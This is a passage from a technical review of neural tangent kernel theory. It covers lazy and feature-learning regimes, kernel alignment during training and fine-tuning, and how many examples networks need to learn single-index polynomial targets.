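Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, measured the combined effect of width and output scale, s. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothes, split into two classes. They used the NTK parametrisation and subtracted each network's starting output. They varied s over 11 orders of magnitude and repeated the experiment at several widths.

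The relative change in the kernel depended almost entirely on s√m, so doubling the scale s had the same effect as quadrupling the width m. When s√m was large, the change fell as 1/(s√m). When s√m was small, the change was larger than the initial kernel and grew roughly as (s√m)^(−1.3) as s√m fell. The test error curves for different widths also lined up once Geiger and colleagues plotted them against s√m and rescaled them. Widening a network at a fixed s therefore moves it towards the lazy regime, but widening it with s proportional to 1/√m keeps it in the same regime. In their 2026 review, Lavie and colleagues give much the same account, but add the learning rate as a third factor.

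Neither regime is always better. In 2019, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and found that its accuracy dropped sharply as s increased. A widened version reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. However, the lazy version reached only 61.0% on its training images, because many directions had such small eigenvalues that they barely trained. Part of the gap therefore comes from unfinished training and does not show how well the kernel would do at convergence.

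Geiger and colleagues also found that a convolutional network did better on CIFAR-10 when its kernel changed. Their fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of handwritten letters. One exception was MNIST reduced to its ten leading principal components, where feature learning was slightly better.

More recent work also separates the amount of kernel change from its usefulness. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on staircase functions, which networks learn from far fewer examples than their initial kernels do. From about 3,000 examples, the kernel appeared to change more with true labels than with shuffled ones, but multiplying the output by 100 removed this difference and hardly affected the test error. For a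 convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed by similar amounts with true and shuffled labels even without rescaling. A large change shows that predictions from K₀ are unreliable, but not that the network will perform better than predicted.

### A network that can be solved exactly

For most networks, theory covers the two extremes and experiments fill in the middle. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved the whole transition for a very simple model, the diagonal linear network:

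f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ².

The network can represent only linear functions of its d inputs, but it is not linear in its weights, so its kernel can change during training. Every weight starts at the same value w₀, which makes the initial output zero. The initial kernel is 8w₀² x·x′, in which every input counts equally.

Gradient flow multiplies w₊ᵢ by some factor and divides w₋ᵢ by the same factor, so their product stays at w₀². Working through the equations gives

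βᵢ = 2w₀² sinh(cᵢ),

where the vector c is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If w₀ is large, the cᵢ are small and sinh(cᵢ) is close to cᵢ, so β itself is a weighted sum of the training inputs. With fewer examples than inputs, many choices of β fit the labels, and this one has the smallest sum of squares Σβᵢ². It is also the solution of kernel regression with the initial kernel and no ridge. If w₀ is small, the cᵢ have to be large. Since sinh grows exponentially, a modest lead in cᵢ becomes an enormous lead in βᵢ, and a few coefficients end up doing nearly all the work.

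Woodworth and colleagues proved that for any w₀ the network finds the β that fits the labels with the smallest value of

w₀² Σ q(βᵢ/w₀²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

The function q(z) is close to z²/4 for small z and grows only slightly faster than |z| for large z. As w₀ shrinks, the penalty therefore moves from the sum of squares to the sum of absolute values Σ|βᵢ|, which favours sparse solutions (those with most coefficients equal to zero).

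A single training example with input (2, 1) and label 2 is enough to show the transition. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0). The last two columns of the table show how much the kernel's weight on each input grows during training.

| Starting weight w₀ | R | β₁ | β₂ | Growth for input 1 | Growth for input 2 |
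|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.08× | 1.02× |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 48× | 4.9× |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 4,975× | 50× |

The difference matters most for sparse targets. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and only r of the d coefficients are nonzero. The initial kernel gives all d linear functions the same eigenvalue, so kernel regression needs on the order of d examples. With d = 10,000 and 1,000 noise-free examples, the error formula gives a test error of 90% of the target's power. The solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values needs only a constant times r log d examples, and r log d is about 92 when r = 10.

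Initial alignment cannot reflect this advantage, because all linear targets of equal power have the same alignment with this kernel, whether or not they are sparse. Alignment is an even worse predictor if the starting weights differ between inputs. The initial kernel then favours the inputs with larger starting weights, and so does a lazily trained network. But as the overall size of the starting weights goes to zero, the penalty approaches Σ|βᵢ| regardless of their relative sizes. In this limit, the number of examples needed to learn a target no longer depends on its alignment with the initial kernel, so even the weak form of the claim fails.

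Real training may never get close to the limit of vanishingly small starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the weights need to be only moderately large to give nearly the minimum-L2-norm solution, but may have to be exponentially small to give nearly the sparsest one. Training from tiny weights also starts slowly, because zero is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes. Deeper versions of the model get close to the sparsest solution from much larger starting weights. At intermediate scales, the relative sizes of the starting weights still affect the result. In experiments with nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initialisations are close to the edge of the kernel regime.

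They also studied a wider version of the model, with k hidden units for each input. Whether training is lazy then depends on σ√k, where σ is the typical size of the starting coefficients. This quantity resembles the s√m of Geiger and colleagues, so a wide enough network can be lazy even if its starting output is close to zero.

### Starting from pretrained weights

Many networks now start from pretrained weights. The definitions still apply, with K₀ as the kernel at those weights. But no formula gives this kernel's eigenfunctions, because they depend on what the network learned in pretraining. Researchers have to measure them by computing the network's gradients.

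The criterion suggests that fine-tuning a pretrained network will often be lazy. If the network already does fairly well on the new task, ‖y − f₀‖ is small, so R is too. Fine-tuning can be lazy even if pretraining was not. Yang and Hu proved that in the infinite-width kernel limit, pretrained features are no better for a new task than random ones, so pretraining is useful only if it was not entirely lazy.

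In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested laziness in language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. They compared each fine-tuned model with a linear approximation around its starting weights, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict identical probabilities. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained to imitate written solutions. In a separate test on 256 examples, reinforcement learning also changed the kernel much less than imitation did.

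These results support near-linearity, with two reservations. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the linear approximation at the weights that real training had reached. This shows that the outputs are close to linear along the path taken, but not that training with a fixed kernel would have reached the same solution. Also, the public models they compared were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

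They measured alignment in a much smaller model. They pretrained a network on MNIST digits, with some classes much rarer than others, then fine-tuned it with a reward of 1 for each correct class. When the pretraining data was more uneven, the pretrained kernel was less aligned with the labels on a set made up mostly of rare classes, and the network took longer to learn that set. The theory predicts this pattern, but they used the uncentred score, which also depends on the class proportions.

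Nguyen and colleagues infer that the same mechanism explains why reinforcement learning improves language models mainly on maths problems they can already often solve. This inference is much less secure, because for the language models they sorted problems by the model's accuracy, not by alignment. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that almost never solves a problem almost never receives a reward, so it has little to learn from, whatever its kernel. They also ran each configuration with a single random seed. Training for longer on only hard problems did raise the share of previously unsolved problems that the model could solve within 128 attempts, while the linear approximation began to break down. This fits their account but does not show whether the breakdown caused the improvement or the reverse.

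How much a pretrained kernel matters also depends on how the network was set up before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed this for diagonal linear networks with separate first-layer and second-layer weights. After pretraining, they keep the first layer, reset the second to a fixed size and make the starting output zero again. Fine-tuning then minimises a penalty on the new coefficients βᵢ, and they derive this penalty exactly. The penalty varies between three extreme forms, in which bᵢ is the coefficient that pretraining learned for input i.

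| Penalty on the new task | One way to reach it | What the network favours |
|---|---|---|
| Σβᵢ²/\|bᵢ\| | tiny initial weights, larger in the first layer than the second | inputs that pretraining used |
| Σβᵢ² | very large initial weights, or a large reset second layer | no particular inputs |
| Σ\|βᵢ\| | first layer much smaller than the second, which is reset near zero | any small set of inputs |

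In the first row, the pretrained kernel's weight on input i is proportional to |bᵢ|, so the penalty is the target's squared kernel norm up to a constant. Alignment at the pretrained weights is informative in this case because it is high for tasks that reuse the inputs that mattered before. In the second row, the kernel weights all inputs almost equally, so all linear targets of equal power are about equally aligned with it. In the third row, fine-tuning replaces the pretrained kernel, so that kernel's input weights no longer affect which targets are favoured.

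A network cannot fully benefit from both reuse and sparsity. Suppose the penalty grows as |βᵢ|^p and falls with the pretrained coefficient as |bᵢ|^(−q). Anguita and colleagues proved that p − q is at least 1, so full reuse (q = 1) requires p = 2, which does not favour sparse solutions. Intermediate settings give some of each benefit and do best when the new task needs only a few of the inputs that pretraining used.

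An experiment with ResNet-18 tested the theory's predictions. The network was pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with 50 random choices of the pair. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and starting with larger weights throughout the network reduced it, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not control how sparse the image tasks were or how much they overlapped, so it tests the effect of the initial weights more directly than the theory's explanation for that effect.

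## How the kernel changes during feature learning

Outside the lazy regime, the kernel changes during training, and its alignment with the training labels usually rises. A two-layer linear network is simple enough to show why.

### How the kernel gains a component along the target

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, studied the network

fₜ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ·x),

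where hidden unit j has incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ. At any time its kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)(wⱼ·x′) + (Σⱼ aⱼ²) x·x′.

The sum over (wⱼ·x)(wⱼ·x′) comes from the gradients for the outgoing weights, and the x·x′ term comes from the gradients for the incoming weights. The x·x′ term weights every input direction equally, so any bias toward the target has to develop in the sum.

Let the target be f(x) = b u·x, where u has length 1 and b is the target's size. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that they have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, and that all the weights start at some small size ε. The output is then close to zero, so the error is almost the whole target. Write pⱼ = wⱼ·u for the part of unit j's incoming weights that lies along the target direction. While the output stays small, gradient flow gives

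daⱼ/dt ≈ b pⱼ and dpⱼ/dt ≈ b aⱼ,

and the other components of wⱼ barely change. A larger aⱼ makes pⱼ grow faster, and a larger pⱼ makes aⱼ grow faster. Their sum grows as exp(bt) and their difference shrinks as exp(−bt), so they soon become nearly equal. Once they are much larger than the random starting weights, the kernel is approximately

K(x, x′) ≈ (Σⱼ aⱼ²) [(u·x)(u·x′) + x·x′].

In a wide network, all linear functions start with roughly equal eigenvalues. The target now has twice the eigenvalue of any linear function perpendicular to it.

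The smallest example has one hidden unit and two whitened inputs. The target is x₁, and the weights start at a = 0.001 and w = (0, 0.001), so the initial kernel is twice as aligned with the irrelevant input x₂ as with x₁.

| Time t | Alignment with x₁ | Alignment with x₁ relative to x₂ | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.000004 | 1.11 | 99.9996% |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 1.80 | 99.997% |
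| 3 | 0.0002 | 1.97 | 99.98% |
| 7.6 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.007% |

By t = 3, the kernel's relative alignment with the two inputs is within 2% of its final value, but the loss has fallen by only 0.02%. After that, the kernel grows about 10,000-fold while its relative alignment barely changes.

### Alignment and faster training

Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, approached the same behaviour from the other end, by asking how a kernel should change if the aim is to reduce the training loss quickly. In their toy model, the features that define the kernel follow the gradient of the loss expected after the next training step. If e is the vector of training errors and h sets how fast the features change, the matrix K + h eeᵀ stays constant throughout training. The errors start at −y, for a network whose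 initial output is zero, and end at zero, so the final kernel is

K∞ = K₀ + h yyᵀ.

In this model, changing the features to speed up training is enough to produce alignment.

A ReLU network with 500 units per hidden layer, trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, reduced its loss much faster than it would have with its kernel frozen at initialisation. Training with the frozen kernel was still slower when that kernel was scaled up to the size of the final one, so the change in the kernel's shape must have contributed to the speed.

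Deep linear networks that start from small weights end with a kernel of the same form, up to an overall factor, with h replaced by the number of hidden layers. Deeper networks should therefore become more aligned. With 100 whitened inputs, the normalised alignment score rises from 0.10 to 0.20 with one hidden layer, and to 0.71 with nine. Shan and Bordelon found the same trend in ReLU networks trained on MNIST, where deeper networks started with about the same alignment as shallower ones and finished with more.

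Their account of two-layer ReLU networks resembles the linear one. A gradient step changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight and to a sum of the inputs weighted by their errors. Early in training, these errors are close to the labels with the sign reversed, so the unit's activations gain a component that follows the labels. The part of the kernel built from inner products of activations therefore grows faster along the label vector than in an average direction, by a factor of order n. The part from the incoming weights grows about equally in all directions. Simulations agreed with the derivation, which assumes that training hardly changes which units are active on which examples.

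The labels in this derivation were random. A kernel can thus align strongly with labels that contain nothing to learn.

### Separate kernels for separate outputs

A classifier with ten outputs has a kernel for each output, plus kernels that couple pairs of outputs. At infinite width in the NTK parametrisation, the ten output kernels are identical and the coupling kernels are zero. Shan and Bordelon found that during training in finite-width networks, each output's kernel becomes more aligned with its own class than with the others. They called this kernel specialisation, and observed it in a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

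In a two-layer network, all outputs share the same hidden activations, so the part of the kernel built from activations cannot specialise to any one output. The part that comes from the hidden units' incoming weights can, because it also depends on the weights connecting those units to each output. Training the output for the digit 3 strengthens its connections to units that are active on 3s. All of those units add to that output's kernel on pairs of 3s, but only about half are also active on another digit, such as 7. The kernel should therefore grow about twice as fast along its own class as along another. Shan and Bordelon measured roughly this ratio when they trained a ReLU network on ten well-separated Gaussian clusters.

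Linear networks lack this mechanism because every hidden unit responds to every input. Shan and Bordelon proved, under a mild symmetry assumption about the targets, that linear networks of any depth cannot specialise. Many measurements average the kernels over outputs, which hides the effect because the average can align with all ten classes whether or not the separate kernels have specialised.

### Silent alignment

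In the table above, the kernel aligns with the target before the loss visibly falls, and afterwards the kernel mainly grows. Atanasov and colleagues named this the silent alignment effect. It happens because alignment takes a time of order 1/b, whatever the size of the starting weights, while the loss starts to fall only once the weights reach a normal size. That takes longer by a factor that increases with the logarithm of 1/ε. If the weights in the example started a thousand times smaller, the loss would fall 6.9 units of time later, but the relative alignment would rise on the same schedule.

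The effect makes the final predictor surprisingly simple. Training predictions obey dfₜ/dt = −K(fₜ − y). If K is a fixed matrix times a growing factor during the whole period when the predictions move, that factor changes the speed of training but not its path. Training therefore ends where it would have ended with a fixed kernel, at

f∞(x) ≈ k∞(x)ᵀK∞⁻¹y,

where k∞ and K∞ come from the final kernel. For a network with q layers, the remaining difference is of order ε^q. The network has learned features, and yet its output is kernel regression, with a kernel that nobody could have written down before training.

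In 2021, Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of 0s and 1s. The kernel's alignment settled at about t = 50, but the loss and the kernel's size did not begin to change until about t = 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A residual network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly.

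In linear networks with three or more layers, the time for the kernel to align and the time to reduce the loss both grow as ε^(−(q−2)), where ε is the scale of the starting weights and q is the number of layers. Smaller starting weights therefore no longer make alignment happen earlier relative to the drop in loss. In simulations, alignment still came first.

### What happens without whitening

Real images vary far more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the weights first grow along Σu instead of the target direction u, because high-variance inputs contribute more to the gradient. Suppose x₁ has nine times the variance of x₂, the two are uncorrelated, and the target is x₁ + x₂. The kernel then turns first towards 9x₁ + x₂, which is 39 degrees from the target direction. The weights must later turn towards x₁ + x₂ to fit the labels, and the alignment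 is no longer silent because this happens while the loss is falling.

Atanasov and colleagues tested this by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. The less they whitened the images, the longer the alignment of a two-layer ReLU network kept changing, and the further the network's output was from regression with the final kernel. Even so, the final kernel described the network much better than the initial one.

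### Vanishing starting weights

Two papers from October 2026 examine what happens as the starting weights approach zero. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, solved a network whose numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow together. A linear target with many outputs splits into independent components, each with its own input direction, output direction and strength b. With whitened inputs, the network's directions align with those of the target in a time that does not depend on the starting size. A component of strength b is learned only at about

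t = log(1/ρ)/(2b),

where ρ is proportional to the square of the starting size. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, a component of strength 2 appears at t = 4.6 and one of strength 0.5 at t = 18.4. The kernel therefore does more than grow in size while the loss falls, because the components enter it one after another, strongest first.

The directions align at a rate that depends on the network's width. If the network has more hidden units than the target has components, the misalignment shrinks exponentially. If it has fewer, it can keep only the strongest components. When many components have similar strength, separating the weakest component it keeps from the strongest one it drops is slow, and the misalignment shrinks only as 1/t, where t is training time.

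Martin and colleagues also point out that the input covariance drops out of the early equations, which suggests that early alignment does not require whitening. This is compatible with the results on unwhitened data, where the early weights align with the correlation between inputs and labels, which is proportional to Σu. Whitening only ensures that this is also the direction the weights must have at the end of training.

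During the silent phase, a network can also lose some of the progress it has made. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found that classifiers with very small starting weights often become accurate, then much less accurate, and finally accurate again. The first rise and most of the collapse happen before the loss has noticeably changed. They saw this in linear networks, in ReLU networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where training and test accuracy rose and fell together.

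Gusev and colleagues could explain the collapse in accuracy for two-layer linear networks. At first the output is tiny and proportional to the whole target, plus noise from the starting weights, most of which averages out in a wide network. The components then grow at different exponential rates. If two components have strengths 2 and 1, their ratio in the average output is 2 at the start and about 400 after three units of time. By then, the noise attached to the strong component can exceed the weak component, and the network misclassifies the examples that depend on the weak one. Accuracy recovers when the strong component stops growing and the weak one catches up. For one synthetic task, they proved that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to nearly zero and later returns to 100%. The collapse does not occur in a two-layer linear network when every component has the same strength.

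### Other ways to an aligned kernel

Kernels can also align without tiny starting weights. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds increased alignment when the learning rate is so large that training runs at the edge of instability. Takakura and Suzuki proved that, for targets that depend on one direction of a d-dimensional input, noisy gradient descent raises the first-layer kernel's alignment from at most order 1/√d to a level that does not shrink as d grows. Their network uses mean-field scaling, and its second layer trains much faster than its first.

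*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) examines how one large gradient step changes the kernel of two-layer networks with high-dimensional inputs. The step increases eigenvalues associated with the target direction and mixes some of the leading eigenfunctions with one another. Updating only the eigenvalues of K₀ would therefore give the wrong kernel.

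### Rotation along one axis

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured in 2021 how the kernel of ordinary convolutional networks changes during training. On the two-class version of CIFAR-10, the share of the label vector captured by LeNet's top 50 kernel eigenvectors grew substantially.

To see whether the kernel had also changed for other targets, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained LeNet on the sign of the 500th eigenfunction of its initial kernel, K₀, and compared the alignment of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions before and after 100 epochs. All the alignments rose because the network's gradients had grown overall, but the 500th rose far more than any other. The relative alignments of the rest hardly changed. The researchers describe this as the kernel rotating along a single axis, which is close to what K₀ + h yyᵀ would predict.

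The rotation made training faster but did not always improve accuracy on test images. A ResNet18 was trained on the sign of the 400th eigenfunction and compared with two linear models, one using the network's initial kernel and the other using its kernel from the end of training. The network and the model with the adapted kernel both fitted the labels much faster than the model with the initial kernel. On test images, however, the model with the adapted kernel was much less accurate than the one with the initial kernel, and about as inaccurate as the network. Most of this loss of accuracy occurred early in training, as kernels taken after only a few epochs already did much worse than the initial one.

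This task suits the initial kernel unusually well because the target comes from one of the kernel's eigenfunctions. On the ordinary two-class CIFAR-10 labels, the same kind of adaptation greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. The eigenfunction result nevertheless shows that adapting to the labels does not always help. The kernel caused the harm, since it was the only difference between the two linear models.

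### Whether more alignment means better generalisation

In a two-layer linear network, alignment can rise during training while the learned function remains the same as the one the initial kernel would have given. Suppose there are 10,000 input dimensions and 1,000 noise-free training examples that are perpendicular to one another and equally long. Training from small weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as regression with the initial kernel x·x′ does. Regression with the final kernel also gives this solution, because the component that the kernel has gained points along it. The eigenvalue for the training labels has doubled relative to the others, but the test error is still 90% of the target's power. The kernel has aligned with only the part of the target visible in the training examples, so alignment with the full target rises by only about 10% relative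 to directions outside the training data.

Göring and colleagues found that the distance the NTK moves is a poor guide to generalisation, although this distance does not measure alignment with the labels. They also counted how many eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel are needed to express 95% of the trained network's output. A small number means the layer has become closely matched to what the network computes. This count did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones, either for a residual network on CIFAR-10 or for a fully connected network on staircase functions.

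Canatar and Pehlevan ran a more direct test in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), comparing 36 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. They measured alignment as the centred score for the kernels of the hidden layers. All the networks reached at least 95% training accuracy, but their test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%.

| Final alignment, measured on | Correlation with test accuracy |
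|---|---|
| Training images | 0.53 |
| Test images | 0.85 |
| Training images, averaged over all layers | 0.83 |
| Test images, averaged over all layers | 0.92 |

More aligned networks tended to generalise better, but one with nearly perfect training alignment in its last two layers reached only 75.2% accuracy on test images. Alignment and test accuracy were linked to different training settings, which helps to explain the weak correlation on training images. Using momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next, had a correlation of 0.94 with training alignment but only 0.45 with test accuracy. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, had a correlation of 0.16 with training alignment and 0.81 with test accuracy.

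Too much alignment can lower test accuracy. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with different output scales s until each had fitted over 99% of its training images. For one network, reducing s from 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.57% to 59.76%. Reducing it further, which strengthens feature learning, lowered the accuracy. The other networks they tested also did best at an intermediate scale.

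Their explanation uses a two-layer ReLU classifier and two Gaussian classes. When the starting weights are small, the hidden units turn towards the average of the training examples in each class, and smaller weights make the alignment closer. This average can be far from the true class mean. If the true mean has length 1 in 1,000 dimensions and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08 per coordinate, the average of 10 examples is typically about 39 degrees away from it. With 1,000 examples, the angle is under 5 degrees, and aligning with the average does little harm. Somewhat larger starting weights leave the units more spread out, which may bring the classifier closer to the true mean, but too much spread leads to ordinary overfitting. The theory describes the direction of the weights, not the NTK itself, and requires cleanly separated training classes.

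### Why final alignment is not a forecast

Alignment at initialisation can be used as a prediction because K₀ does not depend on the labels. If K₀ is well aligned with a target, that alignment comes from the architecture and the inputs, not from fitting the labels.

The final kernel has already adapted to the labels, so high alignment on the training set partly reflects the fitting itself. Suppose the toy model of Shan and Bordelon is given 1,000 examples, each labelled +1 or −1 at random with equal probability, and an initial kernel matrix equal to the identity. The normalised alignment starts at 0.03 and, if h is 0.1, ends at 0.95, though no predictor can do better than chance on new labels. Shan and Bordelon say that their theory covers only the training set and leaves generalisation open.

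Measuring final alignment on held-out images avoids this problem, and in Canatar and Pehlevan's experiments it tracked test accuracy much more closely. But it requires test labels, so it is not a forecast either. It can help explain why a trained network generalises by showing which layers have learned something that carries over to new images.

A trained kernel can still be used to predict learning on a different task, whose labels did not shape it, because it is the initial kernel for that task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect linear approximations around trained weights to work well for fine-tuning on targets similar to the original one, because the kernel has become more aligned with the original target and changed little in other directions.

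## Polynomial targets learned despite poor initial alignment

Some targets depend on only one direction of a high-dimensional input, so that f(x) = g(u·x) for some unit vector u and one-variable function g. Statisticians call this a single-index model, or a multi-index model if there are a few directions. When g is a polynomial of degree k, regression with a fully connected network's initial kernel needs about dᵏ examples to learn the target, where d is the input dimension. A network whose kernel changes during training can learn u first, and then only has to learn a function of one variable. Predictions based on the initial kernel can therefore greatly overestimate the number of examples that a network needs.

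### The gap between a network and its linear approximation

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, calculated the gap between the linear approximation and full training for quadratic targets. They assumed Gaussian inputs, unlimited data and two-layer networks with the activation z². Let ρ be the number of hidden units divided by the input dimension d, with ρ below 1. For the target (u·x)² − 1 and large d, the linear approximation leaves a fraction (1 − ρ)² of the target's power unlearned, while the fully trained network learns all of it. At ρ = 0.5, the errors are 25% and zero.

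The linear approximation can fit the target only along the random directions in which its units start. Training turns the units towards the directions that matter most, and for this target one unit is enough. If all directions matter equally, as they do for |x|² − d, turning the units does not help, and both models leave 50% of the power unlearned.

This gap comes from a shortage of hidden units, not of examples. It disappears for quadratic targets once the network has at least as many units as inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues expected the gap to persist in wider networks for higher-degree polynomials.

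Limited data produces a gap between networks and kernel methods at any width. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a target that is a single hidden unit. Gradient descent on a one-unit network learns it from about d log d examples, where d is the input dimension. Regression with a rotation-invariant kernel still has substantial error even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of d, because the target has polynomial components of arbitrarily high degree.

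The 2020 paper also asks why kernels nevertheless do well on some image datasets. Its answer is that images vary most along the directions that determine their labels. In its model, the target depends on d₀ directions, each with r² times the variance of any other direction. The dimension that matters for kernel regression is then

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

and learning a polynomial of degree k takes about d_eff^k examples. Suppose d = 10,000 and d₀ = 10. A cubic target needs about 10¹² examples if all the variances are equal, 10⁶ if r² = 100, and only 10³ if r² is 1,000 or more. The kernel's disadvantage therefore depends on the inputs as much as on the target.

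Ghorbani and colleagues tested this account on Fashion-MNIST by adding noise to the high-frequency components of the training and test images, which made the variances more equal. On the original images, two-layer networks, their linear approximations and kernel regression had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the accuracy of the linear approximations and kernel regression fell quickly. The networks' accuracy also fell, but it remained much higher than that of the other methods.

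### The information exponent

The number of examples a network needs depends on how hard u is to find. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) answered this for a simple learner in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. The learner is a single unit g(w·x) with the same function g as the target, a weight vector w of length 1, and standard Gaussian inputs. It trains by online gradient descent, which uses each example for only one step.

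Let μ = w·u be the overlap between the learner's direction and the true one. Ben Arous and colleagues showed that the expected squared loss depends on w only through μ:

loss = 2 Σⱼ aⱼ²(1 − μʲ) + noise variance,

where aⱼ is the coefficient of the degree-j Hermite polynomial in g. In high dimensions, a random w is almost perpendicular to u, with μ of order 1/√d. Powers of such a small number shrink fast, so the first nonzero term with j ≥ 1 dominates. Its degree k is the information exponent. The loss falls with μ at a rate proportional to μ^(k−1), so when d = 10,000 and μ = 0.01, the slope is of order 1 for k = 1 but 0.0001 for k = 3.

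The number of examples then follows from a short calculation for k of 3 or more:

1. With step size η/d, each step raises the overlap by about (η/d)μ^(k−1). Starting from 1/√d, it takes about d^(k/2)/η steps to reach a substantial overlap.
2. Each example also moves the overlap randomly by about η/d. Over T steps these movements add up to about η√T/d, which must not exceed the starting overlap of 1/√d. The step size η can therefore be at most about √(d/T).
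3. Using the largest allowed η in the first step gives T = d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this threshold is correct up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed is about d for k = 1 and about d log d for k = 2. When k is at least 2, the initial search uses nearly all the examples. Once the overlap is substantial, a number of additional examples proportional to d is enough to finish, whatever the value of k.

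The table compares these results with regression using a rotation-invariant kernel that has nonzero eigenvalues at all the degrees involved. Here z = u·x, and the counts leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Target | Degree | Information exponent | Examples for the kernel | Examples for online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | d² | d log d |
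| z³ | 3 | 1 | d³ | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 3 | d³ | d² |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 4 | d⁴ | d³ |

The number of examples the kernel needs depends on the highest degree in the target, while the number online gradient descent needs depends on the lowest. The cubic z³ is the sum of 3z and z³ − 3z. The kernel learns the linear part, which holds 60% of the target's power, from about d examples, but it needs about d³ to learn the remaining 40%. The network can learn the direction u from the linear part, which makes the rest easy to learn. Without the linear part, the target is z³ − 3z, which is much harder for the network to learn.

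Ben Arous and colleagues simulated this with d = 3,000. The search took most of the 300,000 examples in the run for z², and most of the 90 million in the run for z³ − 3z. When they started training from an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly for both targets.

The information exponent is not always obvious from a function's formula. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives the example of z²exp(−z²), which behaves like z² near zero but has an exponent of 4.

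Alignment with the initial kernel largely reflects the target's information exponent. An eigenfunction of degree k has an eigenvalue of order d⁻ᵏ, so once the mean is removed, the lowest-degree part of a single-index target dominates A(f). Alignment therefore also falls as d⁻ᵏ, where k is the information exponent. For this learner, the weak form of the claim holds because less aligned targets take more examples, but the strong form fails because the number of examples predicted from the kernel is wrong.

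### Algorithms that need fewer examples

The threshold d^(k−1) depends on the algorithm. Ben Arous and colleagues proved it for online gradient descent that takes small steps and rescales the weights to length 1 after each one. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that online gradient descent without these restrictions still needs roughly d^(k−1) steps on bounded targets. In *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) averaged the loss over nearby weights, which reduces the number of examples to about d^(k/2), or d² instead of d³ for k = 4. This d^(k/2) scaling matches a known lower bound for methods that use the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input.

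Methods that transform the labels can get below that bound. For y = z³ − 3z, the labels have no linear correlation with the true direction because the average of yz is zero. Cubing the labels creates a correlation, since the average of y³z is 324, and lowers the information exponent to 1. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that this exponent is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. An even polynomial cannot reach 1 because any function of an even target is also even. The same paper cites an algorithm of this kind that learns any polynomial of one direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

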